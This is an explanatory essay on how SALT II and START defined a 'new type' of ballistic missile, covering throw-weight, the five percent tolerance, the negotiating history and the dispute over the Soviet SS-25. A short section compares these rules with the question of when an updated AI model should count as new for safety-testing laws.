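# "New Type" Rules for Ballistic Missiles in SALT II and START, and When a Changed AI Model Counts as New

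## Why did missile treaties need to define a "type"?

"New type" rules are clauses in arms control treaties that determine when a changed ballistic missile counts as a different missile from the original. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the two best-known versions into SALT II, signed in 1979, and START I, signed in 1991. Each country wanted to keep repairing and improving its own missiles while preventing the other from introducing a more dangerous missile under an old name. The treaties therefore had to define how much a missile could change before it counted as new, and both sides needed a way to tell whether a given missile had passed that limit.

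SALT stands for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which opened in November 1969, and START stands for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. The missiles at issue were land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). Four agreements are relevant here.

| Agreement | Signed | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 26 May 1972 | In force from October 1972, for a five-year term |
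| SALT II | 18 June 1979 | Never in force; the United States dropped its limits in 1986 |
| START I | 31 July 1991 | In force from December 1994 to December 2009 |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | In force from February 2011 to February 2026 |

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified SALT II. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022), both governments honored its terms anyway until 1986. President Reagan then abandoned it, citing Soviet violations that included a second new type of ICBM, the SS-25.

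### The parts of a missile

A long-range ballistic missile is mostly propellant, held in two or three stacked stages that each have their own rocket motor. The lowest stage burns out and drops away, then the next one fires. The propellant is either liquid, which flows from tanks into an engine, or solid, which fills the motor casing. The front section, above the last stage, holds one or more reentry vehicles, which carry the warheads back through the atmosphere, and often a small maneuvering platform that releases them. It may also hold penetration aids, such as decoys, to confuse missile defenses. A missile that can send each reentry vehicle to a separate target has MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles).

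The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (SALT II, 1979), in the Federation of American Scientists' text, defines two weights that recur throughout this history. Launch weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile at launch. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the reentry vehicles, the devices that release or aim them, and the penetration aids with their release gear. A device for aiming a single reentry vehicle counted toward throw-weight only if it could add no more than 1,000 meters per second to the vehicle's speed, presumably because a more powerful device would act as another stage.

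The Soviet SS-19, a two-stage liquid-fueled ICBM, was mostly fuel. The Federation of American Scientists' *UR-100N / SS-19 STILLETO* lists a launch weight of up to 105.6 tonnes, including 93.1 tonnes of fuel and a payload of 4.35 tonnes, or about four percent of the total. *UR-100 (SS-19)*, from the Washington research center CSIS, gives a launch weight of only 92.7 tonnes. The two launch weights differ by about 12 percent, and SALT II would treat a difference of more than five percent as enough to make a missile new.

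### Why the last four percent mattered

A missile's throw-weight, the weight of the payload it can carry, can be used for one large warhead or several small ones, and its owner can change the load later. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, drew on Soviet archives to list what each missile could carry. The SS-19 took either one warhead of 5.3 megatons or six of 0.4 megatons. The larger SS-18 took one warhead of 20 megatons, eight of mixed sizes, or ten of 0.4 megatons. Replacing the SS-18's single warhead with ten small ones reduced its total yield from 20 megatons to four but allowed it to threaten ten targets.

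Throw-weight therefore limited how many warheads of a given size a missile could carry, regardless of how many it currently carried. American planners saw it as a measure of the Soviet force's potential. The Defense Department's history *SALT II* describes the fear that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs and large throw-weights might destroy the Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBMs, in their silos. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense from 1973 to 1975, argued that equal numbers of missiles or warheads would not be enough and that the two sides needed roughly equal throw-weight. The idea was still current when Reagan opened the START talks in 1982. The Congressional Research Service's *The START Proposal* (1982) describes his plan, which began with a cap of 5,000 warheads on 850 missiles and left total throw-weight to a second phase.

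Not everyone accepted throw-weight as a measure of danger. It limits how powerful a missile's warheads can be, but destroying a hardened silo also takes accuracy. Some in Schlesinger's own department had argued in 1972 that better guidance would eventually make large warheads, and therefore large throw-weights, unnecessary. Archival evidence partly supports these doubts. US intelligence estimated that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would typically miss by 220 to 280 meters, while Podvig found that Soviet planners estimated 350 to 400 meters. The Soviet missiles did have the throw-weight, but the threat Americans inferred from it arrived about a decade later than they expected.

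### Counting by type

The agreements of the 1970s gave neither side the right to inspect the other's missiles. Each relied on national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts. These were much better at tracking flight tests than at identifying what a missile in its silo carried. A satellite, for example, could count silos but not the warheads under a closed nose cone.

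So the negotiators classified each type of missile by its flight tests. Under SALT II, once a country had tested a missile with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as having MIRVs, even if the country had also tested it with a single reentry vehicle. Similarly, if one launcher of a type had been tested for such missiles, all launchers of that type counted toward the treaty's ceilings, including one of 820 launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs.

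In 1979, by Podvig's figures, the Soviet Union had 30 SS-18s that carried one huge warhead each. Under the rule, each of them still counted against the ceiling because the SS-18 had flown with as many as ten reentry vehicles. The negotiators went further for two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, and counted every ICBM launcher there as a MIRV launcher, although some of the silos held older missiles without MIRVs. They also recorded the Minuteman III as tested with seven reentry vehicles. The United States had never deployed it with more than three, and separately promised not to exceed that number.

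Applying rules to whole types of missile spares the two sides an argument about each missile, but it makes the boundary between types important. Suppose a country modifies a missile that has always carried one warhead and tests the modified version with six. If both versions belong to one type, several hundred older missiles may count as having MIRVs, so the country has good reason to call the modified version new. But if the treaty bans new types, the country would much rather call the same missile an improvement of the old one.

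SALT II gave each side a reason to call a missile old and a reason to call it new. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light. An existing type could carry no more reentry vehicles than the largest number it had been tested with, which limited the SS-19 to six, while the new type could carry up to ten. The treaty therefore had to define a "type" to settle whether a missile was legal and how many warheads it could carry.

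### The missing definition in SALT I

In the 1972 Interim Agreement, the two governments had already tried to limit heavy ICBMs without defining "heavy". The agreement froze the number of fixed ICBM launchers, and Article II barred both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs, or for older types deployed before 1964, into launchers for heavy ICBMs of later types. The United States was worried about the SS-9, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes as the largest and most powerful Soviet missile of 1972. The agreement otherwise allowed both sides to modernize and replace their missiles.

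President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev came close to filling the gap on 23 May 1972, three days before the signing. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day records that both spoke of barring any significant growth in silos and in the missiles themselves. Brezhnev asked whether "significant" meant five percent or ten. He also noticed the central problem in this history, which was that the draft allowed "modernization and replacement", and replacement could mean new types and a continued arms race. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, replied that both sides had long since agreed on the word, and Brezhnev let it go. He was less patient about silos. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a transcript from that day in which he said, "You cannot put large missiles into small holes," and Kissinger replied that it was "more complicated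 than that".

Two days later, the limit under discussion covered only the silos. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* records that Kissinger pressed the Soviet side to accept that "significantly" meant 10 to 15 percent. Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers, thought such an exact figure didn't belong in a big document, and asked what they would do about 15½ percent.

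Smirnov's side conceded that point. The Federation of American Scientists' text of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) includes a common understanding of 26 May that silo dimensions would grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent. The two sides reached no such understanding on the missile, so the US delegation issued a unilateral statement regretting that the Soviet delegation would not agree on a common definition of a heavy ICBM. It said the United States would consider any ICBM heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM then in operation on either side. Because the statement was unilateral, it did not bind the Soviet Union.

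Even the silo rule was loose, because "dimensions" could mean depth, diameter or both. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume grows with the depth and with the square of the diameter. Increasing the depth by 15 percent adds 15 percent to the volume, increasing the diameter by 15 percent adds 32 percent (1.15² ≈ 1.32), and increasing both adds 52 percent (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study from a conservative think tank, pointed out this range. It also quoted Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, who held that the full 15 percent applied to one dimension only. A wider missile could also fit in an unchanged silo if it used a "cold launch", in which gas pressure pushes the missile out before its engine ignites. SALT II later replaced the vague wording with a 32 percent limit on added volume,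 which is the increase produced by making a silo 15 percent wider.

This gap allowed the Soviet Union to deploy the SS-19, which did not even need a cold launch. Podvig dates the start of its development to 1970, well before the Soviet delegation declined to define "heavy". CSIS puts its first flight test in April 1973 and its entry into service in 1975, in heavily modified silos of the SS-11, the light missile it replaced. The Heritage Foundation gave the volume of the SS-11 as 69 cubic meters and that of the SS-19 as about 100, an increase of some 45 percent. An increase that large would ordinarily count as "significantly greater", the phrase in the American statement. Yet US intelligence had not found that the silos had grown by more than the permitted 10 to 15 percent. By 1979 the Soviet Union had deployed about 210 SS-19s with six warheads each.

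The United States raised the matter with the Soviet side in early 1975 in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum the two countries had set up for questions of compliance, but it did not allege a breach. A State Department report of July 1979, reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), acknowledged that the size of the SS-19 was "not a violation" and explained that Washington had wanted to stress how much the distinction between light and heavy missiles mattered. The Heritage Foundation was much more critical of the episode but reached nearly the same legal conclusion, that the missile violated the spirit of the agreement as Americans understood it but not its letter. The administration had a motive to play the matter down because it wanted the Senate to approve SALT II, but its critics had no such motive, so the legal point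 seems fairly safe.

It is less clear whether the Soviet side kept the word vague on purpose. The 1970 start date is consistent with this but does not prove it, and the Americans signed knowing that they had no definition.

The SALT II negotiators changed the measure of a heavy ICBM. It was now one with a greater launch weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed on the date of signature. That missile was the SS-19, which had exposed the gap and now became the baseline against which both sides would judge later missiles. But a missile can change in many ways without becoming heavy, and Brezhnev's point about replacement was still open. In November 1974 he and President Ford agreed on a framework for the next treaty at Vladivostok, and it included limits on new types, as the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* recounts.

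### The same question for AI models

A similar problem now arises in rules for artificial intelligence. A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, a large training run on text and other data that produces a base model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). All training after pretraining is post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights with a smaller and more specialized set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts them according to scores for the model's outputs. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which passes abilities to a different set of weights. A developer may update a model many times and keep its name,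 or rename it after a minor change, and other companies may alter it too. If a law requires safety tests for every new model, a test of one copy can cover all identical copies, much as one flight test covered every missile of a type. But after an update, the copies in use are no longer identical to the tested one. If each update is compared only with the version before it, twenty small updates could produce a very different model without any of them counting as new.

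## How did SALT II decide whether a missile was new?

Article X of SALT II kept the phrase that had worried Brezhnev in 1972. It allowed "modernization and replacement" of strategic arms, but only within the treaty's other limits. For ICBMs, the main limit was paragraph 9 of Article IV. It barred both sides from flight-testing or deploying new types of ICBM, meaning types that had not flown by 1 May 1979, about seven weeks before the signing. The only exception was one new type of light ICBM for each side.

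SALT II needed a test for whether a missile belonged to an old type, because a cutoff date doesn't settle that. The test is in the agreed statements and common understandings attached to paragraph 9, which President Carter and Brezhnev signed along with the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' text, an ICBM was new if it differed from those already flown in any one of six respects. Any change in the number of stages or the type of propellant in each stage (liquid or solid) counted. A change in length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight counted only if it was more than five percent.

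### A worked example

This example uses an imaginary three-stage, solid-fuel missile that had flown before the cutoff. It is 20 meters long and 1.80 meters across at its widest, weighs 45 tonnes at launch and has a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms. A modified version still counts as the old type if it meets every condition in the right-hand column.

| Parameter | Baseline | Still the same type |
|---|---|---|
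| Number of stages | 3 | 3 |
| Propellant | Solid in every stage | Solid in every stage |
| Length | 20 m | 19.0 to 21.0 m |
| Largest diameter | 1.80 m | 1.71 to 1.89 m |
| Launch weight | 45 t | 42.75 to 47.25 t |
| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 950 to 1,050 kg |

The owner could lengthen the missile to 20.9 meters and add two tonnes of propellant without making it count as new, but raising only the throw-weight to 1,060 kilograms would make it a new missile.

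The limits also constrain each other. Making a cylinder five percent longer and five percent wider increases its volume by almost 16 percent (1.05³ ≈ 1.158). But the launch weight can rise by only five percent, so most of the added space would have to stay empty or hold something lighter than the old propellant.

The test did not cover many improvements. Guidance was not on the list, so a missile could become far more accurate and remain the same type. An owner could also switch from one liquid fuel to another without making the missile a new type. Because the rule used the whole missile's length and only its largest diameter, an owner could completely redesign an upper stage as long as the missile's overall measurements stayed within five percent.

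The treaty set an exact tolerance but did not record the original measurements needed to apply it. Article IV and its attached statements do not give the length or weight of any existing missile, and the agreed data base covered the numbers of weapons but not their dimensions. Each side had to estimate the other's baseline measurements. The treaty also did not specify which old missile a modified one should be compared with, so the owner could choose the closest one, as the Soviet Union later did with the SS-25.

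The negotiators restricted one missile by name instead of by measurement. The Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, a light ICBM that had flown with a single reentry vehicle. It also agreed not to produce the missile's third stage, its reentry vehicle or the device for aiming that vehicle. Naming a missile and its parts leaves much less to argue about than setting a percentage, but it only works for a missile that both sides already know.

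### Why the baseline had to stay fixed

Changes of less than five percent can add up to a large one if each version becomes the standard for the next. Suppose the owner of the imaginary missile raises its throw-weight by four percent at a time. The first modification brings it to 1,040 kilograms, the second to 1,082 and the fifth to 1,217. No version would count as new if compared only with its predecessor, but after ten modifications the throw-weight would be 1,480 kilograms, 48 percent more than the original.

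SALT II prevented this by comparing every version with the missiles flown by 1 May 1979. The second modification would fail, because 1,082 kilograms is 8.2 percent above the original 1,000. Every version's throw-weight had to stay between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, apart from some exemptions for lighter loads.

The one permitted new type had no baseline because it didn't exist yet in May 1979. Without a baseline, a country could have deployed its new missile and then kept enlarging it, getting two or three new missiles out of a single allowance. The negotiators therefore let the design settle during flight testing and then froze it.

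The number of stages and the type of propellant in each stage, liquid or solid, were fixed from the first launch. The other four features could vary until the 25th launch, or until the last launch before deployment began if that came earlier. Their values at that launch became the new baseline, and the missile then had to stay within five percent of them. That launch also capped the number of reentry vehicles at the largest number the missile had carried in tests so far. The owner had to promptly notify the other side of the dates of the first launch and the launch that set the baseline. Throughout, the missile also had to remain light, meaning it could not exceed the SS-19 in launch weight or throw-weight.

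In the last twelve launches before the freeze, no two values of a parameter could differ by more than ten percent. These were launches 14 to 25 if a country made all 25, or 9 to 20 if it deployed the missile after 20, so a government that might want to deploy early also had to settle its design early. Throw-weights between 960 and 1,050 kilograms would have been acceptable in those twelve flights, but a spread from 940 to 1,050 would not.

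The ten percent limit probably followed from the five percent one, because a band of five percent on either side of a value is about ten percent wide. It stopped a country from flying two quite different missiles under one name and choosing between them at the last moment. The text sets the baseline at the value "established" as of the 25th launch, but doesn't specify whether that means the value on that flight or some average of the preceding ones. The difference could have mattered, since the values could vary by up to ten percent.

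### Carrying less than a full load

Applied strictly, the five percent rule would have discouraged countries from removing warheads, which arms control is supposed to encourage. Removing one warhead might reduce a missile's throw-weight by far more than five percent, and so make a permitted missile forbidden. The treaty therefore let a missile fly with fewer reentry vehicles or penetration aids than the most its type had carried in tests, however much weight that removed.

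Suppose the imaginary missile carries one 600-kilogram reentry vehicle, a 250-kilogram aiming device and 150 kilograms of decoys. Removing the decoys cuts its throw-weight by 15 percent, to 850 kilograms, but it is still the same type. The exemption covered a reduction in the number of reentry vehicles but not in their weight. If the owner kept the decoys and substituted a 520-kilogram reentry vehicle, the throw-weight would fall by only eight percent, to 920 kilograms, but the missile would be new.

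The exemption for propellant was narrower. The owner could go below the five percent limit by loading less propellant only if it also removed reentry vehicles or penetration aids, presumably because a lighter payload needs less fuel to reach the same target. If the owner took three tonnes of propellant out of the imaginary missile and changed nothing else, the launch weight would fall to 42 tonnes and the missile would count as new. The same reduction would be allowed if the owner also removed the decoys. Similar exemptions applied to the one permitted new type, measured against the fullest load it had carried in its tests.

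These exemptions only allowed a missile to become lighter. But a missile with a small warhead and a lot of unused throw-weight could still be dangerous, since its owner might later add more warheads. Paragraph 10 of Article IV addressed this risk for existing types by limiting how many reentry vehicles each could carry, and an attached statement set minimum weights for the reentry vehicles.

The best known of these minimums applied to an existing type of ICBM carrying a single reentry vehicle and a device for aiming it. The reentry vehicle had to weigh at least half of the missile's throw-weight. The reason seems to be that two reentry vehicles that heavy would use all of the throw-weight and leave nothing for the equipment that releases them. On the imaginary missile, the minimum would be 500 kilograms. An owner who substituted a 450-kilogram reentry vehicle and made up the difference with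 heavier decoys would pass the five percent test but break this rule.

A single-warhead missile without an aiming device could not carry a reentry vehicle lighter than the lightest one on any of the same country's ICBMs with MIRVs. An existing type of missile with several reentry vehicles could not carry any lighter than the lightest that type had flown with. In a flight test, a missile could not make more maneuvers for aiming and releasing reentry vehicles than the number of reentry vehicles its type was allowed to carry. This limit applied even if the missile released none, so a country could not use an empty platform to rehearse releasing more.

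### From a total ban to one exception

The Carter administration had wanted much tighter limits. According to a Soviet record of a conversation on 21 March 1977 (Wilson Center, 1977), Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, defended a proposal for deep cuts. He said the United States would give up the MX, its planned mobile ICBM with greater accuracy, in a deal that limited the Soviet Union's heavy missiles.

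The Soviet side objected to that package, and the two governments moved to a three-part framework. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it consisted of a treaty running through 1985, a protocol of about three years for the issues they could not yet settle, and a statement of principles for the next round of talks. The protocol included the qualitative limits on ICBMs, so the ban on new types began as a temporary measure.

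In the summer of 1977 a White House committee decided to propose a "highly restrictive" definition of "new", according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. The definition would have covered any ICBM with a new booster, a different payload (more reentry vehicles, for example) or a changed guidance system, so almost any useful improvement would have made a missile count as new.

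The Americans had softened their definition by the following spring. On 20 April 1978, Vance reported from Moscow in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* that he had given a revised version to Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister. By then the harder question was which missiles to exempt. Each government was willing to ban new missiles if the one it wanted was exempt. The United States wanted to build the MX, which would carry several warheads, and the Soviet Union wanted a single-warhead missile that The Press (1978) described as the successor to the SS-11.

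Gromyko tentatively agreed that evening that the exempt missile could be built with or without MIRVs, but he withdrew his agreement the next morning. According to Vance's second telegram, the Soviet side would now extend the ban to the full term of the treaty, but only if the exempt missile had a single warhead. Gromyko suggested leaving the definition to the delegations in Geneva. Vance replied that any exception depended on a satisfactory definition. This was sensible, because without one a country could build a second new missile and call it old. In late May, according to the State Department's record, Gromyko warned that there would be no agreement at all without a solution on Soviet terms. Vance held that each side should make its own choice.

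They met again in Geneva in July, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces the statement Vance read there. By then each side had offered a total ban, the American one lasting through 1980 and the Soviet one through 1985. The shorter ban would have had little effect on American plans to deploy the MX in the early 1980s, but the longer one would have seriously disrupted them. The Soviets had also offered a ban that exempted only single-warhead missiles, which Vance called "inequitable and unacceptable to us" because the United States had no such missile planned.

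Vance then proposed a compromise in which each side could test one new ICBM of either kind but deploy none before the end of 1985. He also wanted a similar ban on new SLBMs, with one exemption for each side, and limits on changes to individual missile stages and to the platform that releases the reentry vehicles.

Gromyko dismissed this as a ruse to protect American programs and made a counter-offer the same afternoon. Under his offer, each side could test *and* deploy one new ICBM, with or without MIRVs, and there would be no limits on new types of SLBM. In return, he wanted the United States to accept the Soviet position on "all other questions", which he gave as a list ending in "etc." When asked the next day what that included, he narrowed the list to three issues: the number of cruise missiles on each bomber, the timing of reductions, and the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that Washington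 feared could reach the United States.

The exemption in the signed treaty looks a lot like the one Gromyko offered in July. Each side could deploy one new ICBM and equip it as it liked, and paragraph 9 did not apply to SLBMs. The Soviet side also conceded something, since the free choice of warheads had been an American demand. The ban moved from the protocol into the treaty and ran through 1985, and the limits on individual stages were dropped.

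### How the number became five percent

Vance's long statement of July 1978 contains no percentage, but Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*, a report from the last months of the talks in 1979, does. The definition of a new type and the encoding of missile test data were then the two issues still blocking agreement. The United States proposed that a change of more than five percent in either direction should make a missile new. The Soviet side seemed willing to accept five percent for growth but wanted to be able to shrink a missile by 12 percent. For the imaginary missile, that would have lowered the minimum throw-weight from 950 kilograms to 880.

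After a decade of worrying about large Soviet missiles, the United States was also concerned about smaller ones because, Time reported, a smaller missile built with newer, miniaturized technology could be more lethal than the larger one it replaced. If size itself were the only danger, a rule would only need to limit growth. But the American negotiators also treated a change in size as evidence of a new design, and a missile that has shrunk by a tenth is probably as much of a redesign as one that has grown by a tenth.

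The American position largely prevailed. The signed text refers to a difference of more than five percent and gives no separate figure for decreases. The exemptions for lighter loads may be left over from the Soviet wish to shrink missiles, but they apply only when the weight is reduced by removing warheads, decoys and the associated fuel.

The argument for five percent in particular was weak. The United States maintained that a larger change fundamentally altered a missile's characteristics, but that is hard to believe of a missile that has grown from 20 meters to 21.1. Brezhnev had asked in 1972 whether "significant" meant five percent or ten, and either figure might have worked. Five percent looks like a negotiated figure that left room for ordinary improvements while making it hard to pass off a wholly new missile as an old one.

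### Was the limit only "a gesture"?

In the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), Ralph Earle, the last head of the American delegation to the SALT II talks, called the restriction on new types only "a gesture" toward the limits on quality that Washington had hoped to obtain. Critics of the treaty had already made a similar complaint. John Tower, a Republican senator from Texas, told Time in 1979 that the Soviets could keep making qualitative improvements and overcome some of America's technological advantages.

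The rule did little to limit improvements in missile quality, since it did not restrict guidance. It also allowed each government the missile it most wanted, which for the United States was the MX. The treaty was due to expire at the end of 1985.

One new type was still fewer than the Soviet Union was used to deploying. Vance had pointed out in Geneva that it had deployed several new ICBMs since the United States last deployed one, almost a decade earlier, and that most of them had MIRVs and were far larger than the Minuteman III. Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, defended the treaty as a whole by arguing that uncertainty would lead both sides to build extra forces as a hedge. That argument applies well to paragraph 9. If the Soviet side complied, an American planner in 1979 could assume that the next six years would bring at most one new Soviet ICBM, no heavier than the SS-19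 and with no more than ten reentry vehicles.

The definition also supported the limits on reentry vehicles, which probably mattered more than the ban itself. According to the State Department's record, Vance argued in Geneva that limiting the reentry vehicles on both existing and exempted missiles would make a ban on new types more effective and the strategic balance more stable. Without a definition of a new type, the Soviet Union could have put more than ten reentry vehicles on a modified SS-18 and argued that the old limit no longer applied to it.

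Both governments came to want a second new missile, and the way they justified it is perhaps the best evidence that the limit had some force. By 1986 the United States was developing the single-warhead Midgetman in addition to the MX. The Washington Post reported that officials maintained this was no violation because the missile was still far from its first flight test. The Soviet Union had declared the SS-24 as its one new type in 1982 and began flying the SS-25 early the next year, insisting that it was a modernized 1960s missile.

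## Was the Soviet SS-25 a forbidden second new type?

The SS-25 was very probably a forbidden second new type. Figures published after the Cold War suggest that it had much more throw-weight than the SS-13 at intercontinental range, and no single version of the SS-13 seems to come within five percent of it on every parameter. American officials could not show this when they first made the charge, mainly because they knew little about the SS-13.

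### Two missiles from Plesetsk

In late October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a missile with ten warheads, at the Plesetsk test center. It told the United States that this was the one new type SALT II allowed it. On 8 February 1983 it launched a second missile from Plesetsk, which had three solid-fuel stages, a single warhead and a road-mobile launcher. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), the most detailed account from the time, Moscow explained the missile's status only when American officials asked, and then called it a permitted modernization of the SS-13, a three-stage solid-fuel ICBM from the 1960s.

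Officials in Washington soon said privately that the two missiles differed too much in size and throw-weight. But after an interagency review that March, Reagan conceded that it was "difficult to establish and have hard and fast evidence" of a violation. The Soviets had encoded much of the data the missile radioed to the ground. American ships watching the impact area from the Bering Sea were also reportedly out of action for at least one test.

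The official findings grew firmer. In January 1984 Reagan (1984) told Congress that the SS-25 was a "probable violation" of the limit on new types, but admitted that the evidence was "somewhat ambiguous". On 1 February 1985 he publicly announced the violation in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*. Five days later a secret White House directive, *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), called the SS-25 a violation without the word "probable" and cited "convincing evidence" from two years of tests.

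A third report followed on 23 December 1985. It made nine allegations, including one about the SS-25, and the official Soviet news agency, Tass, dismissed them in advance as an "anti-Soviet song and dance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’*. A secret version gave more detail. Gertz (1986), in *Further Cheating by Soviets on Arms Control Uncovered*, reported in the Washington Times that the secret version drew on more than 20 flight tests, called the SS-25 "a completely different missile" and put its throw-weight 50 percent above the SS-13's. Gertz's article is a second-hand account of a leaked document, but the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency publicly gave the same 50 percent figure in 1986, as the Washington Post reported.

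By then the missile was in service. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger confirmed its deployment in October 1985 and called it "an unquestionable violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. Paul Nitze, now Reagan's adviser on arms control, added that it "doesn't look anything like the SS-13". General appearance was not one of the treaty's criteria, so his remark had no legal force.

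The extra tests explain why the administration became more confident. From twenty flights of the SS-25, American analysts could learn what that missile carried, but not what the SS-13 had carried in the 1960s, which they also needed for the comparison.

### Moscow's reply

The Soviet defence relied on that gap. When the Americans raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, and with Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin in May 1983, Soviet officials replied that Washington had inaccurate data on the SS-13's payload and had therefore miscalculated its throw-weight.

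The Soviet government publicly repeated the denial in June 1985, in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. It said that "there exists no second new type of a Soviet strategic missile" and that Washington was presenting a modernized SS-13 as a new missile in order to justify American plans for the MX and the Midgetman.

A year later Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, gave a fuller version of the technical argument. According to the Washington Post, he said the United States had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight and overestimated the SS-25's, citing technicalities that the United States rejected. The Soviet government would not disclose its missiles' specifications, so nobody outside it could check his claim.

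Suppose the SS-25 appeared to have 50 percent more throw-weight than the SS-13, and the Americans were off by the same percentage on both missiles. For the SS-25 to have been allowed, their estimates would have had to be about 18 percent too low for the SS-13 and 18 percent too high for the SS-25. If they were right about the SS-25, the SS-13's true throw-weight would have to be 43 percent above their estimate. An 18 percent error is hard to believe for the SS-25, which they had watched more than 20 times, but a large error about the older SS-13 is easier to believe.

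Miller (1985), who taught defense studies at MIT, recalls in *SALT Shakers* that in the mid-1970s the Soviet Union seemed to be building new missile silos in violation of SALT I, and that it satisfied the United States by showing that the structures did not hold missiles. He thought the SS-25 dispute was also about unclear facts, since the treaty itself was clear. But he reported that Moscow would not discuss compliance with SALT II because the United States had refused to ratify it. The Soviet replies of 1983 suggest that Moscow did discuss it to some extent, though they contained no numbers that the Americans could use.

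### A baseline from the 1960s

The SS-13 was a poor baseline for comparison. The Federation of American Scientists' *RT-2*, a guide page that uses the missile's Soviet name, dates its flight tests from 1966 to 1968. Only four of the 25 test flights from Plesetsk went to full range, and the rest came down on the Kamchatka peninsula. A missile can carry more on a shorter flight than it could carry to the United States, so those flights were a less direct guide to its useful payload. The Soviet Union deployed only 60 SS-13s, which had technical problems, and American intelligence had more important missiles to study. The Federation reported in 1984 that the United States had never obtained complete data on the SS-13's launch weight or throw-weight.

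This undermined one of the reasons for choosing five percent. Negotiators had realized that photography and remote monitoring would probably miss any smaller change. But to detect even a five percent change, an observer must know the old missile about as well as the new one.

The Soviet Union had little choice but to use the SS-13 as the baseline for the SS-25. A missile with three solid-fuel stages could pass only as a version of another such missile, and the only other Soviet ICBM of that kind flown before the cutoff was the SS-16, which SALT II banned by name. The United States could have ruled out the SS-13 as a baseline by listing the missiles each side was allowed to modernize, and the Federation of American Scientists thought it should have.

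People could also disagree about what counted toward throw-weight, which included any device for releasing or aiming reentry vehicles. The SS-25 had such a device, usually called a bus, and the SS-13 did not. On most missiles of the time, the reentry vehicles made up about half of the throw-weight, and the bus with its guidance system and propellant made up much of the rest. Comparing the throw-weights of the SS-25 and SS-13 therefore meant comparing a warhead plus a bus with little more than a warhead.

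Western estimates gave the SS-13 a reentry vehicle of 1,200 pounds, or about 545 kilograms. If the SS-25 had a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms, as later sources suggest, the SS-13 would have needed at least 952 kilograms to be within five percent. The Soviet side had to account for about 400 more kilograms. It may have counted the guidance equipment on the SS-13's last stage, which a missile with a bus would carry on the bus. It may also have used a heavier warhead that the SS-13 could deliver only over a shorter distance. Both are guesses, because Moscow did not publish its calculation.

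### The charge that applied either way

The United States also argued that the SS-25 broke the treaty even if it was only a modified SS-13, as Moscow claimed. This argument did not depend on the SS-13's measurements. Calling the missile an existing type avoided the ban on a second new type, but an existing type with one reentry vehicle and a bus had to put at least half of its throw-weight into the reentry vehicle. American intelligence reportedly put the SS-25's share at between 40 and 50 percent.

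The Soviet side replied that the reentry vehicle did weigh more than half of the throw-weight. It also implied that the missile had flown with a lighter instrument package in place of the real reentry vehicle. This would have damaged the main Soviet defence, because the heavier real vehicle would take the SS-25's throw-weight further from the SS-13's. Suppose that a test payload weighed 1,000 kilograms, with 450 kilograms for the instrument package and 550 for the other equipment. The real reentry vehicle would have to weigh at least 550 kilograms to make up half of the total, which would raise the throw-weight to at least 1,100 kilograms.

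Akhromeyev's claim that the Americans had overestimated the SS-25 avoids this problem. If the other equipment weighed only 450 kilograms, the throw-weight would fall to 900 kilograms, and a 450-kilogram reentry vehicle would be exactly half of it. This correction would help with both charges, so it is a more coherent defence than the instrument package, although the later figures do not support it.

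The treaty may have offered the Soviets another defense. Some American officials expected Moscow to argue that the SS-25 fell under the looser minimum for single-warhead missiles without a bus, because the SS-13 had no bus. The SS-25 would clearly have met that minimum. But the SS-25 did have a bus, so this reading looks strained, and the Soviet side did not pursue it.

The evidence for the American argument was weak. Reagan acknowledged in January 1984 that the argument rested on "the one test for which data are available". The White House reaffirmed it in February 1985 but did not say publicly how many tests then supported it. The measured share was somewhere between 40 and 50 percent, so even a modest error could have made the difference between finding a violation and finding compliance.

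The Federation of American Scientists also doubted that the shortfall mattered, because a reentry vehicle that used 40 percent of the throw-weight left little room for a second one. That is true of a second reentry vehicle of the same weight, but the Soviet Union could also design lighter ones. *RT-2PM*, the Federation guide's page on the SS-25, reports that the Soviet Union later tested the missile at least once with four warheads but took that version no further.

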